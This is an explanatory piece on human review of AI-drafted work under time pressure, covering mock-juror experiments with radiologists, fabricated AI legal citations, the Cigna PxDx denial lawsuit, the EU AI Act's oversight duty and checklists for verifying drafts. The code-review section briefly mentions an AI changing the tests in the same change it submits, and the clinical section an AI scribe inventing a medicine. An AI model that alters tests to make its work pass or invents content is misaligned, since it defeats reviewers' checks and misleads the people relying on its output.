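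The FDA's approach is sensible. If a clinician doesn't have time to test the advice, somebody should have tested the software beforehand, and the maker is best placed to do so. But the guidance isn't binding, and it covers only what the maker must do before selling the software. Whether a program was authorised therefore doesn't settle whether a doctor was negligent in using it, and a doctor who used an authorised program carelessly could still be liable for negligence.

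### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent, so it matters how ordinary people view a disagreement between a doctor and an AI program. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had 1,334 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

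| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI finding fared clearly worse. An AI program that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection, since the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Participants were more lenient in the brain-bleed case if they also learned how often the program raised false alarms. This suggests a hospital should keep a record of those error rates, because a radiologist who dismisses 50 false alarms a week may have an understandable reason for dismissing a real one.

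A later experiment by the same group compared two ways of working. In both, the AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. Just over half did so when the radiologist had first read the scan alone and then looked again with the AI's result. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for effort.

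Participants in these experiments read a short written account and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses on what competent radiologists do, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims end before a jury sees them. The experiments can show which facts make people blame a radiologist more, but they can't predict how often radiologists would lose in court. Neither experiment tested whether jurors would forgive a single reading if the radiologist had only a minute to make it.

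For now, the evidence gives hospitals a reason to budget for two readings and radiologists a reason to record both. Unfortunately, it also gives radiologists an incentive to agree with every AI alarm, since an unnecessary follow-up scan is unlikely to lead to a jury trial.

### A filing due at midnight

A lawyer receives an AI-drafted brief at 10 p.m., with a note that a colleague has checked the citations, and must file it by midnight. This is not an emergency, even if it feels like one to the lawyer, because the court set the deadline in advance and the lawyer could have asked for the draft earlier or for an extension. The lawyer in *Lexos* whose relatives were dying had a far better reason for haste, and the judge still faulted him for not seeking more time.

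A few filings are urgent for reasons outside the lawyer's control. A client may learn at 6 p.m. that the authorities will deport him at 8 a.m., and a lawyer asking a judge to stop the deportation can't spend days researching the law. A reasonable lawyer would file a shorter brief with less research, and few judges would criticise it. But the lawyer would have little excuse for citing an invented case, because looking up a citation takes a couple of minutes and cutting it takes seconds.

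A lawyer who asked for an extension and was refused is harder to judge. The lawyer could not simply have waited, and a judge would probably give the refusal some weight when assessing the lawyer's inquiry and the penalty. But unlike the emergency doctor, who must either give the drug or withhold it, the lawyer can usually leave out the unchecked citation and file a shorter brief.

### A queue set too fast

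In a routine queue, the reviewer is short of time every day, even though there is no emergency. A doctor who approves 45 letters in 90 minutes can't call that pace unexpected after the first week, but may be unable to change it, because a manager decides how many letters arrive and how many people review them. The time pressure is therefore a poor excuse for the hospital, though a somewhat better one for the doctor.

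The best-known dispute over such a queue concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, described a system called PxDx that compared the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims that did not match Cigna's criteria for payment. A Cigna doctor then rejected the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

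According to the investigation, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the time the hurried doctor spends on each letter, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, relying on their insurance plans and state law. The plans said that a medical director, one of the insurer's own doctors, would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. California's health code allowed only a licensed physician, or another competent licensed professional, to deny care as medically unnecessary. This provision is older than Senate Bill 1120 and doesn't mention software.

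In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Cigna argued that two of the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because PxDx had not been used on their claims. It later made the same argument about a third plaintiff. Cigna also said that its process complied with both requirements, because doctors reviewed the claims and could approve or deny them.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of its plans in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* of 31 March 2025. Under that reading, an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this conflicted with the plans' plain language, even if the law gave Cigna the greatest possible latitude to interpret them. He found the state-law argument unpersuasive for the same reasons, and added that doctors who spent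 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. One of its medical officers swore that PxDx denials always came with a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had received no such letter. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so the judge found that PxDx had not processed those three people's claims and dismissed their complaints about the system. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. She had complained that Cigna refused to pay for an ultrasound that its own policy appeared to cover. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits.

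The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so it doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors did what the plaintiffs allege. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had violated the federal law on employee benefits.

The case has since moved slowly towards trial. Abdulhussein Abbas left it in August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026), so only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remain as named plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Lawyers in this case and in *Snyder*, a similar case in Connecticut, were sharing the interviews of Cigna's witnesses.

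Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. Under the proposed timetable, Cigna would reply in January 2027 and written argument would end in March. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

If the plaintiffs prove their account, the doctors' speed will matter mainly as evidence that they made no decision at all. A doctor who said the queue left no time would therefore support the plaintiffs' case. But a ruling for the plaintiffs wouldn't establish how many seconds are enough. A doctor who spent 40 seconds reading the diagnosis and the coverage policy would be a much harder case.

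### What the organisation owes its reviewers

The Cigna plaintiffs sued companies, not individual doctors, which makes sense when the company designed the queue. In negligence cases, an employer is usually liable for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, so an injured patient can sue the hospital without proving that its managers did anything wrong. The organisation may also be at fault itself. In *Wilsher*, Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, who disagreed with the majority about judging doctors by their post, saw no reason in principle why a health authority should escape liability if it failed to provide doctors with enough skill and experience.

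When reviewers are rushed, a claim against the organisation is more suitable than one against the reviewer, because it lets the court examine the staffing decision. The comparison of minutes needed with minutes available could be important evidence. If a hospital knew that its doctors had half the time they needed, it would struggle to argue that the resulting errors were unforeseeable.

An organisation can also pressure reviewers without setting a deadline. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary made nH Predict, has said that the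 program is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage. If the account of the target is accurate, an extra hour per patient would have changed little, because staff would still have had a strong reason to agree with the program.

Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't specify a minimum time per decision, but a reviewer with 1.2 seconds seems to lack the necessary support, and one who risks punishment for disagreeing seems to lack the necessary authority.

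Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out a mismatch between this duty and the one on providers, the companies that develop the systems. Providers must design systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the provider has little control over workload. They also think the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias requires knowing the right decision, which is often unknown. They propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

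Awareness is also a weak remedy, because general warnings about AI errors had inconsistent effects in the experiments. Article 26(2) looks more useful, because a regulator could check staffing, training records and approval logs without having to prove that any single decision was wrong.

The duty on deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists as high-risk by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Even then, it won't cover many hurried approvals. The program that reads the emergency scan would probably count as high-risk, but a law firm's drafting tool or a simple program for writing discharge letters generally would not. The Act provides for fines but doesn't create a right to damages, so an injured patient would still need a claim under national law.

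### A reviewer who objected and then signed

Suppose the doctor with 45 letters emails a manager to say that two minutes per letter is unsafe. The manager does nothing, the doctor keeps approving letters, and a wrong dose in one of them harms a patient. The email will help the patient's claim against the hospital because it proves that management knew of the danger. It is less clear that the email helps the doctor, since it also proves that the doctor knew.

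There is no general rule that an objection ends the signer's responsibility. The junior doctor in *Wilsher* avoided blame because he asked a competent person to check a particular tube, and that person agreed. A complaint about workload passes the problem to a manager but does not get the letter checked. Asking a pharmacist to check one worrying dose would protect the doctor better than repeated emails about staffing, and would be better for the patient.

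Under Rule 5.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, lawyers remain bound by their professional duties even when they act on another person's instructions. A junior lawyer is protected only when following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Whether to file a brief with citations nobody has looked up isn't arguable, so a junior who protests to a partner and then signs the brief is still responsible. The junior may well get a lighter penalty than the partner, as the associate in *Lexos* did.

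How much the objection helps also depends on what would have happened if the reviewer had refused to sign. Holding back 45 discharge letters could leave family doctors without information they need that evening, so a reasonable doctor might send them with a clear note of what nobody has checked. If an error that nobody could have found in two minutes then harmed a patient, the hospital would deserve most of the blame. The doctor would still be responsible for missing an obvious tenfold overdose, or for writing that a check had been done when it had not.

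Refusing to sign does much less harm when the approval would take something away from someone. A doctor at an insurer who has no time to read a patient's file can leave the denial unsigned and pass the claim to someone who has time. If the insurer faces a legal deadline, it can meet it by paying the claim. Signing the denial under protest would be hard to defend, since the patient would lose coverage without the medical decision that the law requires.

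## What to re-verify when time is short, and how to word the approval

A reviewer who can't check everything, and has no good reason to refuse outright, must choose what to test. The order matters, because a 30-second test can show that a draft is unusable, and a reviewer who runs it last will have wasted the time spent on careful reading. This order suits most AI drafts:

1. Ask whether the deadline can move.
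2. List the claims that would do most harm if they were wrong.
3. Set aside what a sound earlier check already covers.
4. Run a cheap test on every item for the worst kind of error.
5. Test fully the claims that carry the decision.
6. Sample the rest at random.
7. If one fabrication appears, stop sampling and check everything.

Steps 4 to 6 resemble the way auditors choose what to test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 1105* gives auditors three methods: testing every item, testing specific items and testing a sample. Testing every item can make sense when software can do it. Specific items may be those that matter most, look suspicious or have a history of error. Auditors may combine the methods in any order, but a reviewer who could run out of time should start with the quickest test.

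### Whether the deadline can move

Getting more time usually helps more than dividing the available time cleverly. A lawyer who needs five minutes to read a cited case can read twelve more cases with an extra hour.

Many deadlines are less strict than they sound. Google's *Emergencies*, part of its published code review advice, defines a hard deadline as one that would be disastrous to miss. Delaying a release by a week doesn't qualify, and missing an important conference often doesn't either. Court deadlines are stricter, but a federal judge can extend many of them for good cause, and the case for an extension is much easier to make before the deadline than after it.

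Sometimes only part of the work is urgent. A family doctor may need a patient's list of medicines tonight but can wait until Thursday for the account of the hospital stay. The hospital doctor can then spend all the available time checking the list.

Asking for more time won't fix a rush that keeps happening. If a team regularly pushes large changes through at the end of a release cycle, Google advises making those changes earlier.

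### What to test and what to set aside

Before reading the draft closely, the reviewer should list the errors that would do the most harm. Harm depends on what the reader will do with a claim and whether anyone is likely to notice the error first. A patient may take a wrong dose the same evening, while a wrong ward name will probably hurt nobody. In a legal brief, the most worrying errors are in the few cases the argument can't do without.

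Without a list, reviewers tend to test whatever looks odd, which is how the local lawyer in *Lexos* came to look up nothing.

The reviewer can then skip re-verifying whatever an earlier check covers, if that check is satisfactory on the five questions about scope, checker, independence, changes and records. A colleague's word is not enough, and a second colleague's word adds little, because under AS 1105 more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality.

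Some checks are so quick that they are worth repeating. For example, a lawyer should look up the cited cases again even after a careful colleague has done so.

### Forty citations in 45 minutes

Suppose the lawyer with the 40-citation brief has 45 minutes left. Suppose also that looking up a case takes 30 seconds, and reading it closely enough to see whether it supports the brief takes five minutes. Both figures are invented, and a long judgment could take far longer. Even at five minutes each, reading all 40 cases would take 200 minutes.

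The lawyer should first look up each case in a legal database and confirm that its name, reference number, court and date belong together. Judges have little patience with invented cases, and this check exposes nearly all of them. It takes 20 minutes for 40 citations. In the remaining 25 minutes, the lawyer can read five cases in full, and should choose mainly those the argument depends on.

The lawyer could instead spend all 45 minutes reading nine randomly chosen cases, or 50 minutes reading ten. The table assumes that the brief contains two bad citations, placed at random, and that each test always finds the kind of error it is designed to detect.

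| Plan | Chance of finding at least one, if both cases are invented | Chance of finding at least one, if both cases are real but misused |
|---|---|---|
| Look up all 40, then read five (45 minutes) | 100% | 24% |
| Read nine at random (45 minutes) | 40% | 40% |
| Read ten at random (50 minutes) | 44% | 44% |

A sample of ten leaves out 30 of the 40 citations, so it has a 30/40 chance of missing a particular bad one. If it does, 29 of the other 39 citations are outside the sample, so the chance of missing the other bad one is 29/39. The chance of missing both is therefore 56% (30/40 × 29/39), which leaves a 44% chance of finding at least one. The chance of finding both is only 6% (10/40 × 9/39).

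The random sample is better at finding misused cases anywhere in the brief. But if the argument depends on five cases, reading those five shows whether the argument has support, while a random sample of nine would include about one of them on average.

A quick search for quoted words can catch many misused cases too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed eleven problems in the *Lexos* brief. Looking up each case would have exposed only two of them, but in eight, the brief quoted words that do not appear in the case it cited. Doing both checks would have caught nine, and finding the other two required reading the case.

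If ten of the 40 citations come with quotations, searching for the quoted words at 30 seconds each takes five minutes. That leaves the lawyer time for one fewer full reading, but it is worthwhile. Noting which court decided each case takes almost no extra time and catches cases from the wrong jurisdiction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found both inaccurate quotations and cases from the wrong jurisdiction among eight bad citations in one side's papers.

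A legal database that checks a whole brief at once would save more time. If it did the look-ups in five minutes instead of 20, the lawyer could read three more cases.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the lawyer reads ten of the brief's 40 citations, chosen at random, and finds all of them sound. If nine of the 40 were bad, the chance of this result would be 31/40 × 30/39 × … × 22/31, or 5.2%. If ten were bad, it would be 3.5%. Statisticians often rule out a possibility only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that convention, the lawyer still can't rule out nine bad citations, nearly a quarter of the total.

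Sampling is useful where a few errors are tolerable. PCAOB's *AS 2315* allows auditors to accept some uncertainty after weighing the time and cost of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Where no uncertainty is justified, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". An auditor therefore examines the largest items one by one and samples the small ones. In a batch of letters, a reviewer can check the spelling of a sample of street names but should check every dose.

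Sampling also works well for exposing a draft with errors throughout. If ten of the 40 citations are bad, a random sample of ten finds at least one 96% of the time, and a sample of two does so 44% of the time. AI errors often come in clusters, so this is a realistic case. A lawyer whose argument depends on three cases should read those three and use the other two readings on random citations. In *Lexos*, the judge found problems with every citation except the generic ones on the test for expert evidence, so reading one at random would probably have exposed the brief.

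The reviewer has to choose the sample at random, for example with a random number generator. Under AS 1105, auditors can't project results from hand-picked items to the rest. If a lawyer reads the five most important cases and finds them sound, the other 35 could easily be worse, because the drafter probably took more care over the important ones and a model is probably less likely to misstate a famous case than an obscure one.

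### After one fabrication

A wrong date in a citation may be a typing error and is little reason to doubt the other citations. An invented case shows that somebody took a citation from a model without looking it up, and other citations in the draft may have been added the same way. Auditors draw a similar distinction under AS 2315, which ordinarily calls for wider consideration of possible implications after they find fraud than after they find an error.

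In the earlier example of clustered errors, a lawyer who finds one bad citation knows there are nine more, so the lawyer should stop sampling.

A lawyer who finds the fake citation at the end of the look-ups has 25 minutes left for a full check that needs more than three hours. They now have a stronger reason to insist on an extension. They could also cut the brief to the cases they have time to read, or decline to sign.

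A lawyer may need to cut citations even if none appears fabricated, because the standard in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) is to read every case cited. A lawyer who looks up 40 cases and reads five has not met it. The Second Circuit held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that Rule 11 also requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. In *How To Avoid an AI Horror Story* (2026), Fox advises lawyers to confirm every citation in their own and their opponents' briefs.

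In those courts, a lawyer with 45 minutes and no extension should skip the separate look-ups, read the nine most useful cases and delete the other 31 citations. The brief may lose some arguments and be less persuasive. But the lawyer can truthfully certify what remains, and a judge rarely needs four cases for a point that one case settles. The longer procedure suits drafts that the reviewer can't cut, or whose readers need the unchecked parts.

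### A clinical note and a code change

Suppose a doctor has five minutes to approve an AI scribe's note of a consultation. Delay can do harm because the doctor's memory is often the main source for checking it, and memory fades. If the deadline can move, it should move to the end of the clinic, not the end of the week.

The errors that could do the most harm are in medicines, doses, allergies and diagnoses, and in words such as "no" or "null" that reverse a finding. The doctor can first go through every medicine and diagnosis in the note and ask, "Did I prescribe or say this?" This takes about a minute and would have caught the Prozac that one scribe invented. The doctor should then compare each new or changed dose with the prescription.

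A sample should start from the consultation or the chart, so that the doctor can catch omissions. The doctor could pick the patient's main worry and the latest test result, then look for both in the note. If the note contains an invented diagnosis, discarding the note and writing three lines by hand is safer than repairing it, since a doctor in a hurry may save the wrong version.

The question about the deadline is often easier for an AI-written code change, because many releases can wait. In a real emergency, such as a serious security hole, Google tells reviewers to focus on speed and on whether the change solves the problem, then review it again more thoroughly afterwards.

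The riskiest lines are those that delete data, move money or change who has access. Existing automatic tests may cover some of these, but the reviewer should first confirm that the AI didn't alter the tests in the same change. The reviewer can then quickly run all the tests and check that every outside package the code uses exists. Next, the reviewer should trigger the original fault, confirm that the change removes it, and read the dangerous lines one at a time. A typical change is short enough to read in full, which is better than sampling it. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the reviewer should send the whole change back.

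A team can usually undo a bad change within minutes, so it can accept more risk than a doctor or a lawyer, unless the change deletes customers' records or exposes their passwords.

### Signing fully, in part or not at all

When time runs out, the reviewer can approve the whole output, approve a stated part of it, pass the decision to someone more senior, or refuse to sign. Full approval is right when the reviewer has tested everything readers will assume was tested. Otherwise, the reviewer needs to know whether the profession permits limited approval.

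Software projects permit partial approval most freely. Under the guidance for Android, Google's phone operating system, reviewers give a change "+1" if other reviewers still need to look at it. Chromium's *Code Reviews*, the policy for the project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires a review from an owner of each directory a change touches, so several people may each approve a part. According to Abseil, a site run by Google engineers, Google also separates approval of a change's style from the other approvals it needs, though one person usually gives them all.

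| Field | Limited approval | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes | Acked-by, often for the approver's own part of the code |
| Android | Yes | "+1", which leaves the decision to others |
| American engineers | Yes | Each engineer seals the segment they prepared |
| Auditors | Yes | A review instead of an audit, or an opinion with stated exceptions |
| Doctors' letters | Sometimes | A note of what the doctor did not check, which may not excuse the doctor |
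| Lawyers under Rule 11 | No for the law, partly for facts | The paper may mark facts that need further investigation |
| Denials of care in California | No | A licensed professional must make the whole decision |
| Biometric matches under the EU's AI Act | No, once the duty applies | Two people must each verify the match |

Adding "citations not checked" to a brief doesn't exempt a lawyer from Rule 11, because a lawyer certifies a paper by presenting it. Lawyers can therefore give limited approval only within the legal team, before anyone files. A local lawyer can give the lead lawyer a list of the cases they have read and withhold their signature until someone has read or removed the others. The Kansas judge reminded two lawyers who had never read the briefs that they did not have to sign.

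Withholding a signature may not protect a supervisor from sanctions. Fox describes *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* (2025), in which a federal court in Mississippi sanctioned a lawyer for failing to catch a colleague's AI errors. The court treated the lawyer as the colleague's supervisor, and the lawyer's name was on the original complaint.

Doctors have more freedom, but insurers reject "signed but not read", and the CMPA discourages "dictated but not read". Both phrases cover the whole document, so the next doctor can't tell which parts may be wrong. "Doses not compared with chart" is better because it tells a family doctor what to check. The doses may still be wrong, though, and a hospital that uses the phrase every day should add reviewers.

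Passing a decision up works only if the other person has the time and skill to make it and agrees to do so. Forwarding a draft at 11:40 p.m. with "please see attached" doesn't hand over the decision. The reviewer should say what they have tested, what still needs testing, and that they have not approved the draft.

A refusal should give the reason and what would change the reviewer's mind. Android's guidance lists some good reasons for giving a change "-1", including missing tests, an incomplete description, or a change so large that the author needs to split it up. A reviewer can use the size objection when an AI tool produces more than anyone can read in the time available. The strongest rejection, "-2", is for changes that put the project at risk.

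### Wording the approval

Readers can't tell from words such as "checked" and "reviewed" what the reviewer did. An approval is clearer if the reviewer names the source and uses a specific verb for the test, such as "compared", "looked up" or "ran".

| Decision | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Sign fully (discharge letter) | "I compared version 3 of this letter with the patient's chart on 7 October and approve it." |
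| Sign for a part (discharge letter) | "I compared the medicines, doses and allergies with the chart. I did not check the account of the hospital stay." |
| Pass up (brief) | "I looked up all 40 cases and read the five listed below. I have not read the other 35 and have not approved the brief. Please read or cut them before we file." |
| Refuse (brief) | "I can't sign this. One of the cases doesn't exist, and I can't read the others before midnight. I suggest we ask for an extension now." |

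Any limit on what was checked belongs beside the approval, where the reader will see it, not in a general disclaimer at the foot of every letter. When evidence comes with a disclaimer, AS 1105 requires auditors to consider how much the disclaimer reduces the evidence's reliability. A family doctor should treat "not checked" the same way.

Some courts also prescribe wording. Robinson and colleagues cite a January 2026 order from Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, a state court, that requires an AI certification on every pleading, motion and proposed order. The federal Fifth Circuit (2026) had concluded that its existing rules were enough to deter misuse of generative AI. Lawyers therefore need to look up the local requirement. Certifying that somebody verified the AI's work when nobody did adds another false statement to the filing.

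### What to record

The reviewer should record what they tested, who tested it, when, and what they relied on. One or two lines are enough:

"M. Okafor reviewed version 7 of the brief on 7 October 2026, from 9:10 to 9:55 p.m. Okafor looked up all 40 cases and read numbers 3, 8, 11, 19 and 27. Okafor relied on J. Lind's comparison of the exhibits with the case file, which Lind made on version 6. The exhibits have not changed since then."

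Some reviewers will hesitate to write this because it proves that they did not read 35 cases, but a vague record offers little protection. The signers in *Lexos* still had to admit to the judge what they had not done. With an honest note, colleagues also learn about the 35 unread cases while there is still time to deal with them.

The note should go where the next reader will look, such as at the top of the draft or in the message it is sent with. A note in a lawyer's private notebook may help defend the lawyer later, but a partner won't see it before filing the brief.

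### Correcting an error that surfaces later

Errors spread when nobody corrects them. Fox describes a 2026 Californian case, *In re Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos & Munoz*, in which one side's lawyer cited a fictitious case, the opposing lawyer repeated the citation, and the trial judge then relied on it in an order. The appeal court held that the judge's reliance on the fictitious case was an abuse of discretion, sanctioned counsel, and held that the appellant had forfeited the claim.

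The reviewer should first warn anyone who may act on the error, then recheck the rest of the document and every other document that shares its text. In *Lexos*, three of the false quotations also appeared in a second brief. If the reviewer relied on someone's earlier check, other documents that passed it also need rechecking.

The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* did not adequately correct or explain the errors in their brief. According to Robinson and colleagues, they sent a revised version after concerns came to light, but it still contained about six AI errors. Their covering email suggested an accident in producing the document and did not mention AI.

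A correction should be easy to notice and should not try to improve the argument. Lexos asked to correct its brief eight days after Overstock exposed the errors, but the judge learned of the problem only months later because nothing in the court's list of filings pointed to it. She also refused the new arguments Lexos had added. A lawyer would do better to file a document called "Notice of false citations" that says, for example, "Our brief of 7 July cites a case that does not exist. We withdraw it. We have now read every other case in the brief and withdraw two more."

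A doctor who discovers a wrong dose in a letter should phone the patient or the family doctor before rewriting it, because the patient may be about to take that dose. The new letter should put the change at the top, for example, "This replaces our letter of 6 October. Methotrexate is 10 mg once a week, not once a day." Otherwise, someone who finds two nearly identical letters in the file may follow the wrong one.

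Software reviewers can withdraw an approval in a few words. In Chromium, a reviewer who has written "LGTM" (looks good to me) cancels it by writing "not LGTM". According to the Linux kernel documentation, developers who drop a Tested-by or Reviewed-by tag should usually say so in the notes with the new version, since a missing tag is easy to overlook. If faulty code is already running, the reviewer should ask the team to undo the change before anyone works on a better one.
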